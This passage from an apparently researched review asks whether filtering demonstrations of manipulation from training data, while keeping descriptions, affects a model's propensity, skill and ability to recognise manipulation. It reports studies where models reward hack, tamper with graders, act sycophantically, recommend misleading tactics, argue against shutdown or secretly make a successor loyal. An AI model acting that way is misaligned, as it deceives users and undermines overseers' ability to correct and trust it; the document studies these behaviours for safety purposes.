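| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and ethics articles added | 20.0% |

The top three rows roughly match three of the four corpora in a clean test of the proposal. The unfiltered text contains both descriptions and demonstrations, the safest pages contain little of either, and the rewritten pages stand in for descriptions. On this measure, the model trained on the rewritten pages did best and the model trained on the safest pages did worst. This is encouraging for keeping descriptions, and it suggests that a filter that removes a whole subject can backfire.

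Training on the safest pages made Maini and colleagues' model more compliant, whereas stricter filters made Longpre and colleagues' models less toxic. The results probably differ because the tests were different. Longpre and colleagues looked at what a pretrained model writes spontaneously. Whether safety training lasts was the subject of the tests by Maini and colleagues, who suggest that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

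The experiment provides much less evidence about the two claims. Attack success measures a model's propensity to comply, not whether the resulting scam or malware would work. Maini and colleagues' main evaluations also don't test whether models can recognise harmful text. The closest test is a set of 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which their safety-trained models refused no more often than the ordinary model did. A model could pass this test by telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but it could also pass by refusing very little.

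Their best results also came from keeping some harmful text. When they used the material in the table and also inserted a warning tag into unsafe passages during pretraining, attack success fell to about 8%. Labelling demonstrations of manipulation in this way might preserve a model's ability to recognize manipulation better than removing them, but it would not stop the model from learning to manipulate.

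### Filtering individual tokens

The most favourable evidence for filtering comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford tried to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving closely related knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because small models are too weak to show the latter.

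Most filters keep or discard whole documents, but Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens so they could remove a medical sentence from an otherwise harmless page. They first labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret, such as "references to health". They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of these features, to capture whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a classifier small enough to run on the whole corpus.

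They compared two ways of handling tokens the classifier flagged. In *loss masking*, a flagged token stays in the model's input, but training doesn't reward the model for predicting it. In *removal*, a placeholder replaces the token in the input.

Loss masking could be useful for mixed documents. With the FBI's warning, for example, a model could learn to diagnose the scammer's message without being trained to write it. However, Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a model may learn something about tokens it only reads. They also tested the method only on a subject, medicine, and not on a type of text. A classifier for medical words would not help find the manipulator's words.

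Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their answers to everyday health questions scored at least ten times lower for correctness than those of unfiltered models. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' ability in biology but did not measurably reduce it in other subjects.

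These tests measure performance, unlike the toxicity studies. The lost medical ability was also hard to restore. An attacker using further training needed 13 times as much text after token removal as after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. The researchers warn that the trend may not continue in much larger models, which might learn from the few passages that a filter misses or from examples in the prompt.

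They also tested whether filtering makes a model harder to control, as the work on toxicity suggests. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Only token removal had this benefit. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one, and the model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

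The filtered models kept a coarse ability to recognize medical text. Probes could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But the filtered models did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. If the same were true of manipulation, a model might notice that something was wrong with a message but be unable to identify the tactic, and recognition requires both.

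### Whether manipulation is more like toxicity or medicine

Rathi and Radford suggest a reason their refusal results differ from earlier results on toxicity. After filtering, medical terms are nearly new to the model, so it can learn to refuse whatever is unfamiliar. Toxic text consists largely of words that also appear in harmless training text, so the model has to distinguish toxic uses from harmless ones, and filtering removes the examples it would learn this from.

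Manipulation resembles toxicity in this respect, and is probably an even harder case. Abuse often contains slurs or profanity, but the toll message reads like an ordinary bill. Filtering by text type would also keep every warning about toll scams, so the model would still be trained on both the words and the subject. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a filtered model to refuse scam requests more readily, even though the medical models refused health questions. The more relevant risk is that the model gets worse at recognizing manipulation, as Longpre and colleagues found with toxicity.

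It is harder to predict how well a filtered model could carry out manipulation. Correct medical answers depend on specific facts, such as drug doses, that a model can't work out from unrelated text. A short scam message is more like an insult, because a model can learn most of what it needs to write either from ordinary documents. Elaborate frauds may be more like medicine, because they follow specialised scripts that rarely appear in everyday writing. But investigators' case reports often explain those scripts, and the proposal would keep the reports.

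The medical results carry over poorly mainly because Rathi and Radford's filter targeted all medical content, including textbooks and advice for patients, much as *Deep Ignorance* targeted a whole area of biology. An equivalent filter for manipulation would remove the FTC's advice along with the scam messages. A medical filter that worked by text type would delete transcripts of consultations but keep the textbooks, and a model trained on those textbooks should score above chance on a medical exam. It might well be worse at talking to patients, which is closer to the loss the proposal is meant to cause, but Rathi and Radford's tests don't measure that.

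Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses. They suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, and they found that a developer could train the missing material back in at a reasonable cost. For manipulation, a bank's fraud team could use a model trained on real scams, so the public model would not have to recognise manipulation as well as an unfiltered one. It would still need to recognise enough to warn a user who pastes in a suspicious message.

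## Training experiments that used descriptions without demonstrations

None of the filtering experiments trained a model on descriptions of a behaviour after removing every demonstration of it. Researchers have come closer in studies of *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model acts on information from its training that is absent from the prompt. They write text that describes a behaviour without giving examples, train a model on it, and test whether the model behaves as described.

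If models easily turn descriptions into skilled behaviour, the performance claim is doubtful. But many of these experiments measure only propensity, because they test behaviour the models were already capable of. Only a few taught models something they could not do before, and none of those taught manipulation.

### Chatbots the model had only read about

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with seven invented chatbots. Pangolin, for example, answers every question in German, and Aardvark replies with the international calling code of whatever country the user mentions. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on descriptions of these chatbots and then asked it to answer as one of them. The prompt named the chatbot but not its task, and the model had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

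Accuracy depended heavily on how varied the wording of the descriptions was. When the training data repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time. It had scored 2% before training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. When they used 300 paraphrases instead, accuracy rose to 17%. Fraud warnings resemble the paraphrases because they are also worded in many ways.

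The models were better at recalling a description than at acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does, but larger models were better at acting on the descriptions. Performance was worse when a model had to combine facts from two documents, such as that a company called Latent makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best model scored 9% on this task.

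GPT-3 could already write German, so it learned from the descriptions when to use that ability. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a tougher test would use tasks with no examples in pretraining. Their result is therefore better evidence about propensity than about performance.

### How text about AI changes what an AI does

Later researchers replaced the one-sentence descriptions with many machine-written articles, papers and posts that state chosen facts, a method called *synthetic document fine-tuning*.

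In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared models trained on two sets of documents. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set described a fictional world in which Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other described a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it and used the related vocabulary about equally often, so any difference between the resulting models should come from what the documents claim, not from their subject.

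The researchers then gave the models tasks that allowed reward hacking. One asked for a favourable phone review, which a model could hack by exaggerating the phone's features and playing down reported faults. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set of documents, or fell to 3.5% after training on the second. The rate for Haiku, another Anthropic model, rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%. However, one mid-sized model hacked no more often after training on documents saying that Claude always does.

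Some of the hacks were manipulative. One model, trained on the first set of documents and given minimal post-training, was asked to design a social media strategy that would be judged only on engagement. In its private notes it considered "potentially misleading or manipulative tactics", and its answer recommended clickbait titles and misleading previews. Hu and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happened. They also measured political sycophancy, in which a model gives the answer that suits the user's stated views, and found that it increased too.

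None of this shows that the models became better at misleading people. If anything, they lost some general ability, because they wrote correct Python functions less often after the document training. More realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects. Attempts to tamper with the code that graded the model's answers fell to zero or nearly zero. The rise in deception disappeared under every version of post-training except one, in which deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. Some sycophancy remained, with no clear pattern.

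These documents were also far more concentrated than anything in an ordinary corpus. Each set contained about 90 to 150 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times at the end of pretraining. Hu and colleagues say that this artificially increased the effect.

*Alignment Pretraining* used a more natural setting, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each test question describes a scenario and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the current model's values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training. Of the two sets of questions, only the first has synthetic documents about similar scenarios.

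| Change to the training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the text. Each one covered an AI's choice in a high-stakes situation and why it avoided the alternative. Research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters on this subject are normally descriptions. So is a film plot summary, because it reports a character's lies in the summariser's words. Science fiction can be a demonstration if an AI character deceives someone in dialogue. The study did not report separate results for each form, and its filter removed fiction and technical discussion together. The study therefore shows that the content of text about AI affects propensity, but not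 whether descriptions and demonstrations have different effects.

Removing text about AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, while adding accounts of well-behaved AI cut them to 9%. This is the most useful comparison for a developer who wants to make a model less inclined to manipulate. The difference persisted after post-training. When the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added accounts chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. This resembles the 4chan experiment, where training on a more toxic corpus produced a model that was easier to correct.

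Filtering by text type would keep reports that AI systems manipulate people, including research papers that warn about it. These two studies suggest that such reports could make a model slightly more likely to manipulate people. Neither study tested whether a model applies descriptions of people, such as warnings about human fraudsters, to itself.

### Why propensity moves so easily

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer a reason that a little training can change behaviour so widely. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B by training a small add-on while leaving the original parameters fixed. They found that the add-on pushed the model's activations in almost the same direction whatever the text was about. The training had produced a form of steering, much like the steering that Li and colleagues used to suppress toxic output.

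In the model trained to prefer safe choices, the direction corresponded to words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues also trained a single fixed direction from scratch, without the add-on, and it worked at least as well on three of their four tasks. They hypothesize that the original model already represents the relevant concept and fine-tuning only pushes the model towards it.

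If this account is right, documents about manipulation could make a model manipulate more often without making it better at manipulating, because they would draw on whatever skill it already had. But the evidence is indirect, because Wang and colleagues mostly trained models on examples of a behaviour and then tested whether they could describe it. For instance, a model trained to make risky choices had to recognise that it was inclined to take risks. They did not test whether learning from descriptions works the same way.

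### Teaching a procedure through instructions

*Programming by Backprop* tests ability more directly, because its models had to carry out procedures that they could not have met before. Its training uses two penalties:

instruction penalty = −log p(*s* | *c*)

execution penalty = −log p(*y* | *c*, *x*)

Here *c* is context that identifies the procedure, *s* is the text of the instructions, *x* is an input, and *y* is the correct output. The first penalty corresponds to training on descriptions of manipulation, and lowering it makes the model better at reciting the instructions. Lowering the second, which corresponds to training on demonstrations, makes the model better at following them.

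Cook and colleagues generated Python functions that perform random arithmetic and gave them invented names, so an untrained model scored zero. The main experiment had two stages:

1. The model trained on the code of 100 functions and on 30 worked examples of each. This taught it how code in its training data relates to the results of running that code.
2. The model trained on the code of another 100 functions, without any worked examples.

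In the test that followed, the model had to give the output of a function from the second stage. The prompt included the function's name and an input, but not its code.

Either stage alone produced little or no ability. After both, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, answered correctly 37% of the time. The researchers also tried teaching the second group of functions through worked examples instead of code, after the same first stage, and found that one piece of code was as effective as up to 100 examples.

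This is the clearest evidence against a strong version of the performance claim, because a model learned to do something new from instructions alone, as long as it had practised turning other instructions into behaviour. It was still much less reliable than a model with the code in its prompt.

Reversing the stages also worked. Models that first read all the code and then practised on half of the functions became able to run some of the others. Reinforcement learning was an especially effective way to practise. A model might therefore read about a tactic in pretraining, be unable to use it, and gain the ability later while practising something else. A developer who tests a filtered model straight after pretraining could miss this.

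Cook and colleagues found the same pattern in a task closer to writing. They invented 200 grammars with different word orders and other rules. They trained models on both rules and example sentences for half of the grammars, and on only the rules for the other half. Models that completed only one of the two training stages did about as well as a program that strings words together at random. Models that completed both did far better on the rules-only grammars, and they wrote the sentences without working them out first.

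### Whether a general model already knows how to follow a description

Ordinary text may already provide the first stage. A grammar book states a rule and gives sentences that follow it. Guides to complaint letters include sample letters, and marketing textbooks quote the advertisements they analyse. Filtering by text type would keep nearly all of this. A model could learn from it to turn advice about writing into writing, and then use a fraud warning to write a scam message, even if the filter had removed every scam message from the training data.

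Berglund and colleagues' results give this some support. GPT-3 reached 17% accuracy without demonstrations of any chatbot, presumably because pretraining had taught it how descriptions of speakers relate to what they say. Accuracy improved when the researchers added demonstrations of three unrelated chatbots.

Cook and colleagues' models are a counterexample. They had been through ordinary pretraining and had learned to follow instructions, yet without the first stage they gained little from reading the code of new functions. Following an instruction in the prompt is evidently easier than following one from memory. Manipulation probably falls between switching to German and applying these functions. It is harder to carry out than switching to German, but a model that reads about false urgency already knows a great deal about deadlines, bills and worried people, whereas it knows nothing related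 to a function with a made-up name.

Some evidence also comes from pretraining itself. Cook and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who found that general procedures in pretraining data, such as code functions, strongly influence how well models solve particular problems of the same kind. Cook and colleagues call this suggestive, because it does not show whether reading an instruction is enough by itself to learn the behaviour. The finding also concerns reasoning problems, where a stated method gives a model most of what it needs to solve the problem.

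Another of their experiments bears on filters that miss some demonstrations. They taught GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, three invented ciphers that shift letters through the alphabet. When trained on demonstrations that mostly used a few common shifts, the model did badly on other shifts, but it performed more evenly when trained on the ciphers' code. It did best when trained on both. By analogy, a model might learn more from a corpus with thousands of fraud warnings and a few surviving scam messages than from the scam messages alone. The number of demonstrations a filter misses may therefore matter more when the descriptions stay in.

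### A head start for later training

A description that gives a model little immediate ability can still make later training more effective. Berglund and colleagues showed this with a version of reward hacking. They used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, on requests for film reviews. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and answering in German earned a bonus of 10. The prompt named Pangolin but did not mention German.

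Models that had read descriptions of Pangolin soon found the bonus for answering in German. After 500 training steps, they answered in German 88% of the time and earned about 9.2 points on average. Models trained the same way but without the descriptions never found the bonus, and their reward levelled off at about 0.95. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, and the descriptions got the models to try German.

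Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a similar advantage when the later training used examples. They told GPT-4o about a chatbot called Axolotl that prefers words beginning with vowels, then fine-tuned it in seven rounds on answers containing more and more of these words. After four rounds, about half of the words in its own answers began with vowels. A model that had not read about Axolotl needed all seven rounds to reach the same share. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no benefit, and the experiment covered only one behaviour.

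Imran and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could identify a chatbot from its answers after training only on descriptions. When given answers in German, it named Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when given no answers. It failed to identify the other two chatbots. Training on descriptions was therefore also unreliable for teaching recognition, although naming a chatbot from memory is a stricter test than labeling a message as manipulative.

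Hu and colleagues found signs that their documents could still make models more prone to seek reward after post-training had hidden the effect. They took models that showed almost no reward-seeking and trained them in an environment that rewarded hacks. All of the models hacked more, but those trained on documents saying that Claude always reward hacks reasoned about maximising reward considerably more often than the others.

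In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the sequence to more realistic training. They gave a model knowledge of reward hacks, through synthetic documents or its prompt, and then used reinforcement learning on coding problems where the hacks would succeed. This training taught the model to use the hacks, and it also became misaligned in other ways.

Something similar could happen with manipulation if a company rewarded a model for sales or for keeping users in conversation. A model that had read why inventing a small debt works on people might try the tactic sooner than one that had not. The same could happen if a fraudster fine-tuned an open model on a few dozen successful messages. A fair test of the proposal would therefore measure manipulation both in the finished model and after a fixed amount of further training.

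### Whether a warning changes the lesson

Descriptions of manipulation usually come with disapproval. The FTC, for example, explains false urgency so that people will resist it. However, experiments on documents that carry disclaimers give reasons to doubt that a model would learn the warning along with the explanation.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents making false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre sprint at the 2024 Olympics. Strongly worded notices before and after each document stated that the content was untrue. Across four tests, the model identified the claims as fictional in only about 9% of its answers, on average no better than a model trained on the same documents without the notices. Models do not have this difficulty when the document and its notices are both in the prompt. Penman suggests that the notices may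 have little effect in training because they make up so few of the tokens.

Penman's remedy changes the training process rather than the documents. It uses small networks to alter the gradient, the adjustment that training makes to the model's parameters. Penman trained these networks by comparing the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a copy told that the material was fictional. When the networks were then used in training on new documents without disclaimers, the model called the claims fictional in 76% to 94% of its answers, depending on the test.

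Penman hopes this could let developers train models on examples of bad behaviour without passing the behaviour on. However, the experiments tested beliefs about facts, not behaviour, and used one fairly small model. A more basic limit is that the model could still repeat the details of an invented claim while labelling them fictional. A model that learned in the same way from the FBI's warning would identify the toll message as a scam but could still reproduce its wording. Such training would help the model recognise manipulation and might lower its propensity to manipulate, but it would do little to reduce its performance when it did.

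Disclaimers attached by a researcher may also represent real warnings poorly. LessWrong forum user gabeorosan reported informally that simply stating that a document is false had little effect in fine-tuning, while attributing it to a known fiction author or adding a credible expert's rebuttal significantly lowered the model's belief in it. The user suggested that these framings work better because they look more like ordinary text. The post includes no figures, but fraud warnings are more like an expert's rebuttal than a repeated disclaimer.

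Berglund and colleagues found that models can also learn which sources are reliable. They attributed conflicting descriptions of chatbots to two fictional news outlets, and the rest of the training data indicated which outlet was right. When one outlet was right 90% of the time, the model agreed with its description of every new chatbot in the test. The test only required the model to state what each chatbot does, not to behave that way itself.

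The type of statement also seems to matter. Hu and colleagues' second set of documents said that Claude never reward hacks, and reward hacking fell. *Alignment Pretraining* got its largest effect from accounts of AI systems that chose well and explained why. In both cases the text said what an AI does, whereas Penman's notices only contradicted the rest of the document. Maini and colleagues' recontextualisation is closer to the first two studies, because it rewrites the whole passage instead of adding a label.

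### Reasons and examples together

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, compared training on examples with training on examples that come with a reason. They taught Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as choosing a gift. In some versions of the training data, a sentence came before each answer. It either stated the policy ("I always put my final answer in" a box) or made a neutral remark about the question.

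| Training data | Answers boxed on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
| Examples with a neutral sentence | 62.5% |
| Examples with the stated policy | 94.5% |
| The same, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |

Stating the policy turned a habit confined to mathematics into a general one. The neutral sentence produced much of the same effect, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other neutral sentences gave rates between 21.5% and 62.5%, so the content of the policy accounts for only part of the gain.

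Two further experiments had similar results. Models expressed more concern for animals, or argued harder against being shut down, when their training answers gave explicit reasons for those attitudes than when the answers gave ordinary practical reasons. Neither experiment included a comparison with answers that gave no reasons.

These results all concern propensity, since the model could already draw a box, and none of the models learned from reasons alone. But the results suggest how descriptions might combine with demonstrations left in the data. Scam messages about tolls might teach a model to write about tolls, while an explanation of why the messages work could lead it to use the same tactic elsewhere.

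The last row of the table is also relevant to *loss masking*, which Rathi and Radford used to let a model read a passage without training it to produce that passage. De la Fuente and Conmy masked the boxed answers in this way, and the model learned to produce boxes anyway. Masking the scammer's words in a fraud warning might therefore achieve less than a developer hopes if the surrounding text explains what the scammer is doing. The parallel is imperfect because the model had learned to write the policy as a statement about itself and then acted consistently with it, whereas a fraud warning describes somebody else.

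### From a program to a person who resists

The results on ability come from procedures that are easier to write down than manipulation. A Python function specifies every step, so any model that follows it correctly will get the same output. An instruction such as "Create a sense of urgency" leaves the model to choose the pretext, the amount of money to request, the deadline and the tone. Cook and colleagues found that even arithmetic functions were harder to learn from descriptions in English than from code, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Fraud warnings are written in ordinary language, and their writers have no reason to include every step.

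The input to a function also stays the same while the function runs, but a target of manipulation may answer back, ask for proof, go quiet or phone a relative. A description can cover only a few of the possible responses, so the model is in the same position as Ryle's chess player.

Long conversations also give errors more chances to accumulate. As a hypothetical example, if a fraud needs ten suitable moves in a row and a model makes each one 90% of the time, the fraud would succeed in about 35% of conversations (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 70% per move, it would succeed in about 3%. A small loss of skill on each move could therefore make a long fraud such as a romance scam much less likely to succeed, and removing demonstrations seems most likely to help in these cases.

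The same calculation is only partly reassuring, because real targets forgive some mistakes and a fraudster who can run thousands of conversations at almost no cost may be content with succeeding in 3% of them. Reasoning in writing before each reply may also help a model, since it made Cook and colleagues' models more accurate at running functions they had learned only from code.

A test exploit also differs from manipulation in how quickly feedback arrives. Running the exploit shows immediately whether it worked, which is why reinforcement learning could build so quickly on what the model had learned from the documents. Feedback on a long fraud is much slower. A scam text about an unpaid toll gets a quick response, involves no further conversation and follows a simple pattern, so it has more in common with Cook and colleagues' invented grammars than with a romance scam. These experiments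 give little reason to expect that a model trained on descriptions alone would be much worse at writing such texts.

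## Whether recognising manipulation requires examples of it

If descriptions alone can teach a model to write a simple scam, removing demonstrations protects less than the proposal's supporters hope. Removing them would at least do little damage if the recognition claim is true, meaning that descriptions also teach a model to spot a scam. The studies closest to a direct test of this claim give explanations or examples of manipulation to models or people that have already seen a lot of it. They can show what an explanation or a labelled example adds, but not how well a model or person that had never seen a demonstration would recognise manipulation.

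### Better judgement or more suspicion

A detector can catch more manipulation by getting better at telling manipulative messages from honest ones, which psychologists call *discrimination*, or by flagging more messages of every kind, which is a change in *response bias*. In an invented example, three versions of a model each read 100 scam messages and 100 honest ones.

| Version | Scams flagged | Honest messages flagged | d′ |
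|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 1.1 |
| More suspicious | 80 | 40 | 1.1 |
| Better at discriminating | 80 | 20 | 1.7 |

The last column is a standard measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(share of scams flagged) − z(share of honest messages flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A detector that flags at random has a d′ of 0. For the original model, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. For the suspicious version, it is 0.84 − (−0.25), which is the same, because that version differs from the original only in flagging things on less evidence. A test containing only scams would give the suspicious version and the better one the same score.

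Filtering by text type could easily produce the suspicious version, because honest bills share many of the features that fraud warnings list.

Accuracy can hide the same problem. Roughly 70% of the examples in the main datasets on manipulation are manipulative, so a detector that flags everything would be about 70% accurate on them.

### What a prompt adds

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 4,000 dialogues between pairs of film characters, and several later teams adopted it. Three students judged whether each dialogue contained manipulation. If it did, they chose from 11 tactics, such as feigning innocence and playing the victim, and five vulnerabilities, such as naivety and low self-esteem. All three agreed on 2,915 dialogues, 69% of which were manipulative.

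The students applied a broad definition, under which manipulation is using language to influence or control someone's psychological state for the manipulator's benefit. One of the tactics, "persuasion or seduction", includes logical reasoning that lowers someone's defences. A model that applies a narrower definition could therefore disagree with the students without having missed anything.

The basic prompt asked whether a dialogue contained "elements of mental manipulation", without defining the term. Wang and colleagues then added three example dialogues to the prompt, along with the right answers. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, repeated both tests on a different sample and added two more. In one, GPT-4 reasoned step by step before answering. In the other, called intent-aware prompting, it first summarised what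 each speaker was trying to achieve, then used the summaries to judge the dialogue. This method draws on psychological research that links resistance to manipulation with the ability to infer other people's intentions.

| What GPT-4 received | Manipulative dialogues flagged | Other dialogues flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt (Wang and colleagues) | 68% | 40% | 0.7 |
| Three examples, two of them manipulative (Wang and colleagues) | 79% | 42% | 1.0 |
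| Basic prompt (Ma and colleagues) | 69% | 36% | 0.9 |
| Three examples, one of them manipulative (Ma and colleagues) | 70% | 35% | 0.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Ma and colleagues) | 74% | 37% | 1.0 |
| Summaries of intent (Ma and colleagues) | 79% | 41% | 1.0 |

The percentages and d′ values are calculated from the two teams' published counts and scores. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 was right 66% of the time in the first study, slightly less often than if it had flagged every dialogue.

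Examples helped in one study and made almost no difference in the other, perhaps because the mix of examples differed. GPT-4 flagged more dialogues after seeing two manipulative examples and one harmless one, but not after one manipulative example and two harmless ones. Chance may also have contributed, since the basic prompt alone gave a d′ of 0.7 in one study and 0.9 in the other.

Ma and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4 missed 30% fewer manipulative dialogues with summaries of intent. Much of this came from GPT-4 flagging more dialogues overall, including harmless ones, and d′, which measures how well it told the two apart, rose only from about 0.9 to 1.0. The summaries contained no examples, so a theory of what to look for helped at least as much as three demonstrations, though neither helped much.

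The same prompt had the opposite effect on a much smaller model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, tried it on Qwen2.5-3B with the film dialogues. The model flagged 28% of manipulative dialogues, down from 62%, and 12% of the others, down from 36%. Its d′ fell only from about 0.7 to 0.6. Asking about intent had made GPT-4 flag more dialogues and Qwen flag fewer, but it had little effect on how well either model could tell manipulative dialogues from the rest.

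SELF-PERCEPT is another prompt based on psychological theory, in this case the idea that people infer their own attitudes by observing their own behaviour. Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) had the model list what each speaker says and does, including mismatches between the two, then infer the speakers' attitudes and choose from a list of tactics. They tested the prompt on the film dialogues and on 220 new ones from the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants often scheme against one another.

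On the *Survivor* dialogues, GPT-4o identified the tactics correctly 27% of the time with a plain prompt, 39% with examples and 42% with SELF-PERCEPT. This again suggests that a good procedure can work as well as a few examples. But the published scores are not quite consistent. For GPT-4o with SELF-PERCEPT, Khanna and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) of 0.31, recall (the share of true cases found) of 0.20 and an F1 score of 0.37. F1 combines precision and recall and cannot exceed their average. They may have averaged the scores across tactics in different ways, but the small differences between prompts deserve little weight.

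### Definitions compared with labelled examples

Recognition also requires naming the tactic, and for this task Wang and colleagues put definitions in the prompt. Playing the victim, for example, was defined as portraying oneself as a victim to gain sympathy or attention, or to divert attention from one's own misconduct. They tested models with definitions alone, with definitions and two worked examples, and after fine-tuning on labelled dialogues. RoBERTa, the smallest model, is an older one that can classify text but not hold a conversation. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

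| Model and material | Tactics | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, definitions | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, definitions and two examples | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B, definitions | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Llama-2-13B, definitions and two examples | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Given definitions, GPT-4 Turbo identified vulnerabilities as well as RoBERTa did after training on labelled dialogues, and it was not much worse at identifying tactics. Llama-2-13B, a weaker model, gained far more from labelled examples. GPT-4 Turbo was not tested without definitions, so we don't know how much they improved its score.

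Given the definitions, GPT-4 Turbo applied some labels far too often. It found 88% of the cases in which a character played the victim, but only 6% of the dialogues it gave this label deserved it. For denial, it found 86% of cases, but only 18% of the dialogues it gave this label were labelled correctly. Like fraud warnings, the definitions don't indicate how common a tactic's features are in ordinary conversation, where people often complain of their troubles and deny things without manipulating anyone.

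Fine-tuning on labelled dialogues made Llama-2-13B less prone to flag nearly everything as manipulative in the yes-or-no test. Before fine-tuning, it flagged 398 of 399 manipulative dialogues and 176 of 184 others (96%). Afterwards, it flagged 83% of the manipulative ones and 38% of the others, a d′ of about 1.3. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on seven datasets covering other subjects, such as hate speech, stress and depression, but it still flagged nearly everything.

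### Examples with explanations

The best results come from training on examples and explanations together. Gao and colleagues built a training method called MentalMAD and a second dataset, ReaMent, with 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos. They had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, explain why each training dialogue was or wasn't manipulative. It also wrote wrong explanations with corrections, and new dialogues modelled on the labelled ones. They then trained small models on all of this.

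The table shows how one of them, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini, performed on ReaMent dialogues that were not in its training data. "Labels and explanations" refers to an existing method that Gao and colleagues used for comparison.

| Detector | Manipulative dialogues flagged | Other dialogues flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat, no extra training | 94% | 85% | 0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extra training | 71% | 57% | 0.4 |
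| Phi-3.5-Mini, no extra training | 95% | 84% | 0.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, labels | 92% | 66% | 1.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, labels and explanations | 90% | 47% | 1.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, MentalMAD | 83% | 23% | 1.7 |

GPT-5 Chat's accuracy of 70.9% makes it look better than it was, because flagging everything as manipulative would have scored almost exactly the same. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.2%, which understates how much better it became at distinguishing manipulative from non-manipulative text. Explanations added at least as much to Phi-3.5-Mini's performance as labels did. The results were less consistent for the other small models, and explanations without the rest of MentalMAD slightly lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy.

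These results support keeping some demonstrations, since every version of the training included them. They also show why descriptions of manipulation may explain manipulative dialogues better than harmless ones. The larger model usefully explained manipulative dialogues, pointing to a presumptuous question or a backhanded compliment, but for harmless dialogues it mostly listed tactics that were absent. Corrections of wrong explanations helped because they gave reasons why something that looked manipulative was not, which most public warnings don't do.

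But a model trained on labelled dialogues partly learns where a particular group of annotators draws the line. The ReaMent annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and the same 12 people labelled both the training and test data. GPT-5 Chat may have applied a different standard. This is less of a problem for fraud, because a toll message is either genuine or not.

### Finding the liars in a game

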